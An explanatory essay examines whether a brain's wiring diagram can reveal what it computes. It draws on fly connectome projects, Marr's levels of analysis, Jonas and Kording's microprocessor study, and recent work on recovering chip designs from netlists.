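# Can a Brain's Wiring Diagram Reveal What the Brain Computes?

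## What a connectome records, and what it means to infer function from it

A connectome is a map of a nervous system that records which neurons connect to which and, where the imaging is fine enough, through how many synapses. Biologists published the first one, of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, in 1986, after about a decade of tracing cells by hand, and for a long time very few other animals had one. Laboratories have since mapped the brain and nerve cord of the adult fruit fly more than once, along with small blocks of mouse and human cortex. These maps have made an old question practical: how much can anyone work out about what a brain does from its wiring diagram? Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues call the question open in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026). Part of the difficulty is that people mean different things by "what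 the brain does" and differ in how much they rely on besides the diagram.

### Neurons, synapses and sign

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along another fibre, the axon, which can reach thousands of other cells. Many neurons signal by firing, or sending a brief electrical pulse down the axon. At a synapse, where the axon meets another cell, the pulse triggers the release of a chemical called a transmitter, which crosses a tiny gap and acts on receptor molecules in the receiving cell. This makes the receiving cell more likely to fire if the connection is excitatory and less likely if it is inhibitory. Neuroscientists call this property the sign of the connection.

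A synapse's sign, meaning whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell, depends mainly on the transmitter that the sending cell releases, but also on the receiving cell's receptors, as Nern, Loesche and colleagues (2025) explain in *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*. In the fly, acetylcholine generally excites and GABA generally inhibits, while glutamate can do either. Other chemicals, such as dopamine and serotonin, often act as neuromodulators, which change how neurons and synapses respond, sometimes across a whole circuit. Some pairs of neurons communicate without transmitters, through direct electrical connections called gap junctions.

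### From a piece of tissue to a table

The finest branches of a fly neuron are less than 200 nanometres across, too thin for an ordinary light microscope to follow among densely packed neighbours. Connectome projects therefore use electron microscopes to image the tissue at every depth. Some laboratories cut the tissue into thousands of slices and image each one. Others image the face of a block of tissue, shave off a thin layer and repeat.

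In *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, UKRI, Britain's public research funder, describes how researchers mapped the central nervous system of a male fly. They cut the nervous system, which is the size of a poppy seed, into 66 pieces and then shaved off layers about one ten-thousandth the width of a human hair. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven microscopes ran for 13 months and produced an image of 160 trillion volume elements, each 8 nanometres on a side.

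Software does most of the tracing. One neural network marks all the parts of each cell across the images, and other software detects synapses. The tracing breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one often enough that people have to check it. For the male fly, this proofreading took an estimated 44 person-years. Each row of the resulting table gives a sending neuron, a receiving neuron and the number of synapses between them. Berg and colleagues' table has 25.6 million rows.

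The table has errors and gaps. In the male fly, nearly one in five of the synapses that the software reported were false, and it missed nearly one in five of the real ones. A larger gap comes from fine twigs that nobody has yet attached to a neuron, which leaves only 40.1 per cent of the detected connections with a proofread neuron at both ends. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 per cent of synapses in the map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord have identified cells on both sides. So when researchers call a fly connectome complete, they mean that it contains nearly all the neurons, not nearly all the synapses.

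This loss does limited damage to strong connections, because in the fly they consist of many synapses and some of those survive. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2023) counted two neurons as connected only if the software had found at least five synapses between them. They reasoned that independent errors would rarely accumulate on the same pair. Bates and colleagues also found that the relative synapse counts between cell types agreed closely with those in earlier maps. Weak connections are recorded less reliably, and a threshold of five discards them.

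Identifying transmitters takes a further step, because the images do not show them directly and human experts cannot reliably recognise them from the appearance of insect synapses. Earlier laboratory work had established the transmitter for only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 cell types in the fly's central brain. *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (Eckstein, Bates and colleagues, 2024) used several hundred of those types to train an image classifier. The classifier predicts which of six transmitters a synapse releases from a cube of the image around it, 640 nanometres on a side. It was correct for 87 per cent of synapses on neurons absent from its training. Most fly neurons are thought to release a single transmitter of this kind, so the researchers then assigned each neuron the transmitter predicted most often across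 its synapses, which was correct for 94 per cent of neurons.

The remaining mistakes tend to affect whole cell types. The classifier assigned dopamine to the Kenyon cells, the main neurons in the fly's centre for learning about smells, but they release acetylcholine. It found only about a third of the cell types known to release serotonin. In a simulation, an error about a cell type can put the wrong sign on every connection those cells make, whereas scattered errors would partly cancel out.

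### How large the maps are

The worm has 302 neurons and fewer than ten thousand synapses. Berg and colleagues counted 166,691 neurons in the male fly, whose map the journal *Cell* published in September 2026. UKRI reported 124 million synaptic connections, which is about how many of the 312 million detected contacts have a proofread neuron at each end.

Bates and colleagues report 155,916 proofread or roughly proofread neurons in the female fly's brain and nerve cord. This count is easy to confuse with the 172,433 units in the simulation that Minnick and colleagues built from the same map. The second number is higher partly because it includes 6,404 cells labelled in the map as something other than neurons. Those cells hold 0.07 per cent of the output synapses, so they make little difference to the simulation's behaviour.

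Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, mapped roughly a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain, containing more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Before removing the tissue, they recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in it while the mouse watched videos. In 1979 Francis Crick gave almost exactly this combination, the wiring of a cubic millimetre and the firing of its neurons, as an example of something it was no use asking for. The team, however, has proofread only some of the neurons, and the sample is far less than 1 per cent of a mouse brain, so many of its axons come from or lead to places outside the map.

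### Activity, behaviour and computation

"Function" can mean the activity of neurons over time, the behaviour of the animal, or the computation a circuit performs. *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) discusses an example that shows how much these differ. In the brainstem of cats, monkeys and goldfish, a network receives signals encoding how fast the eyes should move and sends out signals encoding where they should point. Someone who could predict the firing of each cell in the network would have explained its activity. A simulation of the network that moved a model eye to the right place and held it there would have reproduced a behaviour.

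To explain the computation, one has to say both that the network integrates, meaning that it adds up velocity over time, and why it integrates instead of, say, multiplying. The distance an eye has travelled is the integral of its velocity, so a circuit that must turn velocity into position has to integrate.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A good enough statistical model might predict every cell's firing without revealing that the network is an integrator. Theorists worked out that it was one by comparing its inputs with its outputs, without modeling each cell. A simulated animal can also behave correctly for the wrong reason, for instance because its programmers built the necessary computation into the rules that link the network to the body.

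The usual vocabulary for this comes from David Marr, a vision scientist whose book *Vision* (1982) set out three levels at which one can analyse a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why. The level of representation and algorithm concerns how the system encodes its inputs and outputs and by what steps it gets from one to the other. The implementation level concerns the physical parts. Marr's own illustration was an adding machine. That it adds is a fact at the computational level, whether it uses Arabic, Roman or binary numerals is a matter of representation, and the wheels or transistors belong to implementation. (An earlier paper, Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, listed four levels, with mechanisms separate from hardware. The version with three is the one that stuck.)

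A connectome describes a brain at the level of implementation, and the question is how much we can infer from it about higher levels, such as the algorithm. Sometimes the inference looks easy. Bechtel and Shagrir point to a pattern from molecular biology in which two elements inhibit each other. In simulations, this pattern acts as a switch that stays in its new state after flipping, across a broad range of parameter values. If neurons wired this way behave similarly, someone who finds the pattern in a connectome can make a decent guess at the algorithm without measuring much else.

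The "why" is harder to infer from a connectome. On Bechtel and Shagrir's reading of Marr, it depends on the world outside the circuit. For example, eye position is the integral of eye velocity, but a table of brainstem synapses doesn't contain that fact. Other philosophers dispute this reading and think the computational level states only which function the system computes, which a map and a good simulation might be enough to determine.

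### What "wiring alone" can mean

Strictly, inferring function from wiring alone would mean starting with only a table of connections, without knowing which cells are sensory, which drive muscles or which inhibit. Hardly anyone attempts this with a fly. Even predictions of whether a connection excites or inhibits depend on laboratory work, since Eckstein and colleagues needed cells with known transmitters to train their classifier. Labels such as "smell receptor" or "leg motor neuron" draw on decades of anatomy.

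Researchers usually test wiring plus general knowledge, meaning facts that nobody measured in the mapped animal, such as how a typical neuron responds to input, which transmitters inhibit, and what job the circuit has. Minnick and colleagues, for example, took every parameter from an earlier model of the fly brain, fitted nothing in their basic network, and looked at which known behaviours it produced.

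Other groups build a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system, then tune the quantities the connectome does not record until the network performs a visual task. In *Connectomes*, a review of fly research, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) count the need for tuning among the clearest demonstrations that anatomy constrains activity without determining it. The tuning did, however, use a task and needed no recordings from the cells whose responses the network later predicted. Which point a reader emphasizes will depend on whether they think it is legitimate to use knowledge of the task when inferring function from wiring.

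The most generous version of inferring function from a connectome also allows recordings from the same circuit, which the mouse sample provides. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) suggest training machine-learning models on such paired data, so that the recordings supply the synaptic strengths and neuronal properties that the anatomy lacks. This may well give the best predictions, but they are also the weakest evidence about wiring, because a model fitted to the recordings might have done nearly as well without the map. The only way to tell is to compare it with a model fitted to the same recordings without the map.

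### Two arguments for doubt

The missing-information argument is about what the table leaves out. In a simple simulation, the input one neuron gets from another is the sender's activity multiplied by the number of synapses, their sign, and the strength of a single synapse. What the receiver does with its total input depends on how excitable it is and how fast it responds. The table supplies the number of synapses and, with the classifier's help, their sign, but not the other quantities. If function depends on those, two brains with identical tables could work differently, and studying the tables would never reveal the difference.

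The interpretation argument holds that complete data about a system do not by themselves explain what the system computes. Its best-known support is a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried neuroscientists' standard methods on a microprocessor whose wiring they knew in full. Better measurement could eventually resolve the missing-information argument, but it would not resolve this one, because the concepts and methods needed to interpret the data would still be lacking.

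Supporters of connectomics acknowledge its limits more than their publicity might suggest. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, a post announcing the male fly map, says that such maps "begin to reveal the mechanics of how all brains work". But Viren Jain, who leads Google's connectomics team and co-wrote the post, also wrote with the Harvard biologist Jeff Lichtman that "structure alone is insufficient". They admit that a grand synthesis of genes, wiring and behaviour has proved elusive even in the worm, about forty years after its map appeared.

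They answer the interpretation argument by changing the goal. Evolution, they argue, leaves behind tweaks and kludges that resist any explanation simple enough for a person to hold in mind. In their view, scientists should judge their understanding by whether a model can simulate a circuit's activity, predict what happens when someone silences a neuron or cuts a connection, and generate realistic new wiring. The proposal is coherent, and the first two tests are demanding. But it shifts the goal from explaining computation to predicting activity, so a model could pass and still not explain why the eye circuit integrates.

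Kyllmann and Keesey call connectomes "necessary" but not sufficient, and say they are most useful when researchers repeatedly use the wiring to make a precise prediction and then test it by experiment. "Necessary" is a strong word, since their own review notes that physiologists and geneticists had worked out a good deal about how flies detect motion before any connectome of the circuit existed. The claim is easier to defend for a whole nervous system, where nobody can probe every cell individually. Kyllmann and Keesey also cite the microprocessor study to argue that no one could reverse-engineer a chip without its wiring diagram. This is compatible with the sceptics' use of the study, because a diagram can be indispensable and still fall well short of an explanation.

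The sceptics' position has also changed. Dorkenwald and colleagues recall that doubts about neuron-level wiring diagrams were once common largely because nobody had the technology to make them. That objection no longer applies to the fly. Sceptics now deny that a circuit's activity can be read directly from its connections, and some deny that reproducing the activity would count as an explanation. They can still accept that the map is useful. The remaining dispute is about how tightly it constrains function. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a range of opinion, from seeing the map as only a weak constraint to seeing it as the proper starting point for simulating a brain.

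## The microprocessor study

The interpretation argument is hard to test on a brain because nobody has a correct account of the brain to check an analysis against. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes a circular problem in which researchers need the data to tell whether their algorithms work, but need the algorithms to tell whether the data are useful. One way out is to study something people already understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated a 1970s computer chip as if it were a newly mapped animal, to see how much of its known workings neuroscientists' usual methods would recover.

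### Lazebnik's radio

The idea came from Lazebnik (2002), a biologist who studied how cells kill themselves. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik complained that the more facts the field collected, the less anyone seemed to understand. Following a school mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, Lazebnik imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio. The radio had about a hundred parts, comparable to the number of molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway.

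The imagined biologists buy a large supply of working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Removing the wire to a long extendable rod stops the music, so they name the rod the Most Important Component. Another laboratory then shows that some radios play without the rod and need a graphite object instead. The laboratories argue until somebody finds a switch that determines which of the two the radio uses. The biologists eventually catalogue every part and connection, and the effect of removing each part. They can replace a part that has visibly burnt, but they probably can't repair a radio with several parts out of tune, because a part's appearance and connections don't show whether it is in tune.

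Lazebnik thought an engineer would do better largely because of engineers' language. A circuit diagram gives the key values of each part, such as the capacitance of a capacitor, and its standard notation lets a reader recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device. His comparison already contains both arguments for doubt about connectomes, that the biologists lack some of the numbers and that they lack the concepts needed to recognise which parts form a unit.

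Jonas and Kording wanted a system more complex than a radio but still well understood. They chose a microprocessor, which also had the advantage of complete data.

### A chip mapped like a brain

The MOS 6502 went on sale in 1975. It ran the Apple I, and an almost identical version, the 6507, ran Atari's games console. The 3,510 transistors in its wiring diagram act as switches. Each has three terminals, and the voltage on one of them, the gate, determines whether current can flow between the other two.

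Engineers had laid the chip out by hand on drafting boards, and no digital version of the layout was available. James, Silverman and Silverman (2010), in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, describe how they recovered it from photographs, much as connectome projects recover neurons from microscope images. They removed the casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the chip's surface, then stripped the chip down to its lowest layer and photographed that layer. They traced the shapes in each layer and used simple geometric rules to convert them into a list of transistors and connections. For instance, there is a transistor where a gate wire crosses a strip of conducting silicon.

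The team made eight errors among more than 20,000 components, a far lower rate than in the fly maps, and corrected all of them as they worked. The chip's map had one gap, a further 1,018 transistors that the photographs did not show. These transistors hold wires at a high voltage unless something else pulls them low, and the team inferred them from the rest of the circuit.

Every transistor responds to its inputs in the same known way, so a simulator needed little more than the list of connections. The team also mapped the console's graphics chip, and the two simulated chips together ran real Atari games, as Cox (2011) recounts in *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*. Jonas and Kording used an optimised simulator that output the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. It ran at a thousand clock cycles a second, compared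 with about a million for the real chip.

Three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, stood in for an animal's behaviours. The games ran without a player because the simulator was too slow for play and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware for a player's input. Each "behaviour" was ten seconds of a game starting up and drawing its pictures, or more than 250 frames per game.

### What an explanation of the chip contains

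Computer science students study a processor layer by layer. At the top layer, the chip repeatedly fetches the next instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. An instruction may change a value inside the chip or send one back to memory. The chip keeps the values it is working on in registers, which hold one byte (eight binary digits) each. Three of them are called X, Y and S, and another, the accumulator, holds results. The arithmetic logic unit performs sums and logical operations.

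Decoding an instruction means turning it into on and off signals on a set of control lines. NESdev Wiki's *6502 datapath* lists these lines. One puts the contents of the X register onto a shared set of wires called the SB bus, and another copies whatever is on the bus into X. Others choose which values enter the arithmetic unit and whether it adds them, shifts them or combines them digit by digit. The chip mostly moves bytes along shared wires in the right order.

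The arithmetic unit contains a circuit for adding two bytes, and that circuit contains smaller ones that each add a single pair of binary digits. Each smaller circuit outputs a sum, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and a carry, which is 1 if both are. The carry goes to the next column, as in addition on paper. These small adders consist of logic gates, such as the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Each gate consists of a few transistors.

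At every layer, an engineer can say how the outputs depend on the inputs and then ignore the layer below. Someone who knows what a register does can follow a program without thinking about transistors, and many electrical engineering students could name several ways to build a circuit that does the same job. Jonas and Kording also discuss Marr's levels, but they judge each method by whether it would lead an investigator some way towards this layered description.

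### Sorting transistors by their connections

For the wiring diagram they used a method they had developed two years earlier. Jonas and Kording (2015), in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, start from a table of which cells connect to which and how far apart they are. They assume that every cell belongs to one hidden type, and that the chance of a connection from one cell to another depends only on their types and the distance between them. In the basic version the probability is

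p = a + (b − a) / (1 + e^((d − m)/s))

where d is the distance between the cells. The probability is highest, close to b, when the cells are near each other and falls towards a, a low background rate that allows for errors in the data. It has fallen halfway when d equals m, and s determines how gradual the fall is. Each pair of types has its own m and s, so one type might connect only to close neighbours of another type while connecting to a third at any distance. For the chip they adjusted the formula, giving each pair of types its own maximum b and using a single s throughout.

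The program infers the number of types from the data. It assumes that a cell is more likely to belong to a large type than a small one, with some chance that it belongs to a new type. It starts from a random grouping and repeatedly reassigns cells and adjusts the values in the formula, moving towards groupings that make the observed connections probable. Jonas and Kording ran the program at least 20 times from different starting points. The output is a set of groups and, for each pair of groups, a curve that relates connection probability to distance.

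The method does reasonably well on nervous systems. Given 950 mouse retina cells and the depths of the cells and their synapses, it recovered the broad classes that anatomists use, though it merged many of their 71 finer types. In the roundworm, it produced groups made up mostly of motor neurons, sensory neurons or interneurons (neurons that link other neurons), with some odd mixtures. So if the method reveals little about the chip, the reason is not a general inability to find cell types.

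The basic model has only one kind of connection, but a transistor has three terminals, so Jonas and Kording made six tables for the chip, one for each pairing of terminals in each direction. They analysed only the region that contains the X, Y and S registers, which they located by eye.

The program found five main groups there. One consists of clocked transistors, which store a binary digit and work in time with the chip's clock. Another controls how the three registers write to and read from the SB bus, which corresponds to real control lines in the datapath. A third controls the arithmetic unit. The transistors in the last two groups mostly serve as inverters, turning a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. They have one terminal connected to ground, and the two groups differ in which terminal that is. Nobody could consistently tell the two non-gate terminals apart in the photographs, so this split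 may well reflect arbitrary labelling.

In 2015 Jonas and Kording presented this result as a success because computer architects would recognise the groups. Two years later they called it "superficially impressive" and said it brought them nowhere near understanding how the processor works. One reason they gave was that the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the program had sorted different uses of the same part. Those uses arose from a mixture of local and chip-wide circuitry.

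The result also depended heavily on the original schematics. Jonas and Kording consulted them to identify the groups, and would otherwise have had five unnamed sets of transistors with characteristic connections. An investigator who had never heard of a register would not have known to analyse that region.

The model also describes connections statistically, by type and distance, but whether a circuit adds depends on exactly which output goes to which input. If an adder were rewired so that its carry went to the wrong column, its sums would be wrong, yet the transistor types and connection probabilities could stay almost the same. Grouping the 3,510 transistors is a sensible first step, and "this one is an inverter" is a true statement about function. But the steps from inverters to adders, and from adders to a machine that follows instructions, are missing.

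### Breaking one transistor at a time

Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal or patient can no longer do after that part is damaged. Jonas and Kording tested every transistor in the simulated chip this way. They forced one transistor at a time permanently on, started each game and checked whether the chip drew the first frame.

The damage had no effect on any game for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one count is slightly wrong.) The test was coarse, because a game that drew its first frame and then crashed would have counted as unharmed.

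The reasoning that assigns a mental faculty to a patch of brain would imply that some of the 186 transistors are for Donkey Kong and others are for Space Invaders. Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading", because no part of the chip is specialised for a game. Each transistor helps with some simple function, such as adding, that any program might need. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games tested that uses a certain instruction while starting up, a transistor needed only for that instruction will look specific to Donkey Kong until someone tests a fourth game that also uses it.

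The experiment did establish correct causal facts, such as that a particular transistor stuck in a particular state stops a particular game. Hardly any brain experiment can match that precision. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas calls the gulf between knowing such a fact and understanding how the transistor helps to compute "incredibly vast".

With more control over the software, Jonas and Kording could have made the chip perform the same arithmetic operation at every step. The transistors whose loss mattered would then have been the ones that contribute to that operation. Jonas and Kording point out that neuroscientists also lack this kind of control, since it is extremely difficult to find a behaviour that uses only one aspect of a brain.

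### Recording from a working chip

The other analyses used the chip's activity. Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike, like the firing of a neuron, and the resulting records looked surprisingly like those from real neurons.

A tuning curve shows how a neuron's firing rate varies with some feature of the world. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn, but none of the five examples in the paper is directly involved in setting brightness. The tuning probably arose because the chip does different things at different stages of a game.

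The correlation analysis also correctly detected coordination across the chip but did not reveal its purpose. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated all the transistors as independent was badly wrong about how often many of them switched together.

Averaging the activity of neighbouring transistors, roughly as an electrode or brain scanner averages over neurons, produced rhythms that differed from region to region, with a spread of frequencies much like the brain's. The rhythms may reflect real repetition in the chip's activity, but their particular frequencies and locations are by-products of the computation and reveal little about how information flows.

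Granger causality tests whether one signal's past improves predictions of another signal, beyond what the second signal's own past provides. Applied to the averaged signals, it correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator and that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts about recent results. But it also wrongly showed communication between two independent parts of the decoder during Donkey Kong, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall.

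Dimensionality reduction compresses the activity of all the transistors into a few underlying signals. Jonas and Kording extracted six, chosen by hand because that number gave the most interpretable result, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the six followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. These were the study's best findings, but almost any processor has these features, and they don't explain how this one adds two numbers or selects its next operation.

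Many of the results resembled published findings about brains. The chip produced brain-like rhythms and correlations that had little to do with how it works. This should lower confidence in what such findings reveal about how brains work.

### What Jonas and Kording concluded

Jonas and Kording consider connectomics useful. Their own study depended on the chip's wiring diagram, which let them simulate the chip perfectly. But as of 2017, they knew of no algorithm for inferring function from anatomy that went much beyond sorting cells into types. None of their analyses recovered the chip's organisation into decoder, registers and arithmetic unit, and they thought it "far from obvious" how a connectome would lead to an understanding of the brain.

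They also say that the chip was the easier case. A transistor's response to its inputs is fixed and known, whereas neurons are far more complex and behave partly at random. Even so, none of the methods they tried revealed how the chip worked, and they expected the same difficulty with a connectome that recorded every neuron's properties.

Some of their wording goes further than this, such as the claim that even unlimited data would be "in no way sufficient" for a real understanding of the brain. They tested a set of common methods, used in what they call a naive way, and the failure of those methods cannot show that all others would fail. They conclude more carefully that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but would not do so with their current approaches. They also advise scepticism about generalising from processors to brains, and most of their critics have focused on that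 generalisation.

Their suggested improvements include experiments that isolate one computation, and analysis methods designed to find hierarchy or compare several processors. Above all, they wanted better theories. If they had known even that processors contain adders, they could have searched the wiring for one. People who did know such things found the same diagram very informative. Cox describes a December 2010 conference talk in which the programmer Michael Steil used the recovered circuit to explain details of how the 6502 works, including undocumented features.

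## Whether the microprocessor result carries over to brains

The interpretation argument depends on generalising from the chip to brains. In full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Jonas and Kording had complete data about the chip.
2. Standard methods of analysis did not recover the chip's organisation from those data.
3. Brains are no easier to analyse than the chip.
4. So more data of the same kind will not, by themselves, explain how brains compute.

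"By themselves" could mean only that people need some theory to interpret data, which hardly anyone would dispute. It could also mean that even with a perfect connectome and recordings from every neuron, neuroscientists would end up about where Jonas and Kording did, with many true facts about the system but no account of how it works. Whether to believe this stronger claim depends on why the methods failed on the chip.

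### One gate, four operations

Besides the chip's wiring, Jonas and Kording knew how a transistor responds to its inputs and what many of the signals stood for. A single gate shows how much this knowledge adds to a wiring diagram.

In one kind of logic gate, a pull-up connects the output wire to the power supply and holds it at a high voltage unless current drains to ground. Two transistors sit in series between the wire and ground, so current can drain only when both conduct. Each transistor has its own input and conducts when that input is high. The output is therefore low when both inputs are high, and high otherwise. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, this is a NAND gate.

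If each transistor conducted on a low input instead, the connections would stay the same. But the output would be low only when both inputs were low, which would make the gate an OR gate.

| Input voltages | Output if the transistors conduct on high | Output if they conduct on low |
|---|---|---|
| low, low | high | low |
| low, high | high | high |
| high, low | high | high |
| high, high | low | high |

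The choice of which voltage stands for 1 matters just as much. With the original transistors, let high stand for 0 and low for 1. The output is then 1 only when both inputs are 0, so the same device, with the same voltages at every moment, is a NOR gate. (Making both changes at once gives AND.)

Testing a transistor would show which kind the gate contains, so that uncertainty falls under the missing-information argument. The corresponding unknowns in a connectome are how a neuron responds to input and whether it excites or inhibits its targets. But no measurement inside the gate would show whether a high voltage means 1. That depends on how the rest of the machine uses the output, and eventually on something outside the machine, such as a screen where a 1 lights up a pixel. The problem is somewhat smaller for brains, because receptors and muscles connect certain signals to the world, though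 the connection is looser for a neuron many synapses away from both.

Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, encountered the problem of unknown elements in a circuit of only 43 gates. They gave each type of gate a false label, for example calling every AND gate an OR, and tried to work out the true functions from the wiring. Simulation narrowed the possible combinations of functions to 379. They then had language models rewrite the circuit under the true combination and eight of the others, to see whether the true one would give the shortest description. It did, but the difference was only about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

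### Better methods have recovered chip designs

Jonas and Kording said that they had used common methods naively, so a critic could reply that the methods were at fault, not the data. Engineers routinely recover designs from chips, which supports this reply. In *Hardware Reverse Engineering*, Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2019) wrote that "with sufficient resources reverse engineering will always succeed", and that the open question is how much it costs. They started from this assumption and did not try to prove it, but successful cases are well documented.

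*Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (2008) describes how Nohl, Evans and colleagues recovered a secret cipher from the Mifare Classic, a chip in contactless cards such as London's Oyster card. They dissolved the plastic card in acetone, then polished down the chip and photographed it layer by layer. The chip had several thousand logic gates but only about 70 types, so once they had worked out what each type did, image-matching software could find the other gates of each type. They also knew that a cipher of this kind had to have a register of at least 48 bits and a number of XOR gates, whose output is 1 when their two inputs differ. They found these parts in one corner of the chip and traced the connections only there and in a neighbouring circuit, which had an output but no input and looked like a random number generator.

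This is much like the search for an adder that Jonas and Kording described. However, the circuit did not show which data entered the cipher or in what order. Nohl and colleagues had not traced the control logic, but they noted that even complete knowledge of the hardware would not have revealed what the memory cells held. They guessed that the secret key and the card's identity number entered the cipher one after the other, and tested this by altering both and checking which altered pairs a card reader still accepted.

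Engineers have since automated much of this work. Efe and colleagues start from a netlist, a list of gates and their connections, with every name removed. Their system divides the netlist into pieces and has language models rewrite each piece in the kind of code engineers use to design chips, where "add one to the counter" can replace a long chain of gates. A separate program then either proves that the new version behaves exactly like the original or finds an input on which they differ. A gate-by-gate copy would also pass this check, so the researchers counted a design as recovered only if the final code passed and had over 60 per cent fewer logical operators than the netlist.

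Success depended on where the system cut the netlist. On two test circuits, general methods that look for densely connected groups of gates or cut as few connections as possible never led to a recovery. The successful method grouped the cells that store bits by their shared control signals and similar connections, and kept each group together with all the logic that determines its next value. Across the main tests, the system succeeded in 88 of 119 runs, compared with 7 of 152 attempts in which a model received the whole netlist at once. One of the recovered circuits was a processor core with 1,648 gates, roughly the size of the 6502 if each gate takes a few transistors.

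The researchers did not try their method on the 6502, and it would probably need adapting. But Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTLREX*, also succeeded with other circuits, recovering exact high-level descriptions of all 30 in a set from a chip-design contest.

So complete wiring data can be enough to recover much of a chip's organisation if the investigator has the right knowledge. Efe and colleagues' system relied on knowing what each gate does and on assuming that the circuit stores its state in registers driven by a single clock. The language models had also learned how people write hardware code, and in some cases a model may have remembered a public design. One model recovered a published serial-port circuit from the whole netlist in four of five attempts, but when the researchers changed the circuit's behaviour in four places, it returned only gate-level copies. The system that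 worked piece by piece used a smaller model and recovered the altered circuit in all three runs.

Neuroscientists start with much less information. The fly has thousands of cell types, and for most of them nobody has measured how the cell responds to its inputs. Nobody knows what in a brain corresponds to a register, if anything does. Brains have no design manual, but evolution reuses cell types and small circuit patterns, so researchers who understand a pattern in one animal can look for it in another. A netlist with known gates fully determines what a circuit does, so an investigator can automatically test any proposed description of the circuit against it. The same test on a brain would require the rules for its neurons as well as its connectome.

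### Three games were a poor set of experiments

Jonas and Kording agreed that they would have learned more from experiments isolating one operation than from three games starting up. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a response published by Stanford's neuroscience institute, Benster describes a better programme. An experimenter would apply voltages to a single transistor and watch its output. Doing the same with a handful of transistors would reveal the gates, and the experimenter would then move on to larger circuits such as adders. The wiring diagram would show how these modules fit together, and Benster thinks the result might satisfy an electrical engineer.

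Neuroscientists can do some of this. Benster discusses a study of larval zebrafish in which the experimenters imaged nearly all the neurons in the brain, picked out small groups by their activity, and stimulated them directly to see which other neurons responded. The next step up is difficult because the programme assumes there are modules to find, and, as Benster acknowledges, nobody knows whether a brain divides into a hierarchy as a processor does.

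The complaint about experiments is valid for the tests in which Jonas and Kording damaged transistors or recorded from them. It does not explain why their analysis of the wiring revealed so little, since that analysis did not use the games.

Without a wiring diagram, good experiments may also fail to reveal what a circuit computes. *ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 18 circuits that they could run but not open. The agents chose their own inputs, observed the outputs, and had six hours to build a working replacement. Only 15.7 per cent of the attempts passed every test. In half of the trials, the researchers also told the agents what the circuit was for and what each pin did. This raised the average score from 28.3 to 31.8 per cent, but the share of attempts that passed every test stayed the same. Two of the six agents did far better than the others, and many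 of the circuits were much larger than those Efe and colleagues used, so the gap between the two studies doesn't measure the value of a wiring diagram. Still, the agents had nearly complete freedom to experiment and usually failed, even when they knew the circuit's purpose.

### A processor runs programs, and many brain circuits do one job

The 6502 can run any program written for it. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's cartridge, not in the chip's wiring, so even a perfect analysis of the chip would not have found them. This is the main objection in a 2017 reply to Jonas and Kording on the blog SelfAwarePatterns. Brains are roughly a million times slower than computers, and an engineer who had to work with such slow parts would build each function into the hardware instead of running it as software. On this view, the fair test would have been to damage the chip and see whether it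 could still add, compare or load a value. The blogger also points out that damage to a particular part of a brain often removes a particular ability, which did not happen with the chip and its games. According to the post, Jonas answered that nobody can be sure the brain has no large layer of something like software.

That answer is true but does not help much, because evidence from brain damage supports the objection. Jonas and Kording themselves wrote that a large mammal's brain is in many ways far more specialised than the processor. A better answer is that the registers, decoder and arithmetic unit they failed to recover are all hardware.

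Specialisation makes interpretation easier in one respect, because a researcher who knows what a circuit is for can form a hypothesis about what it must contain. Nohl and colleagues did this with the cipher, and fly researchers have explained some circuits in a similar way. But knowing where a function is located does not reveal how it works, so if losing a brain region prevents someone from recognising faces, researchers still have to find out how that region recognises them.

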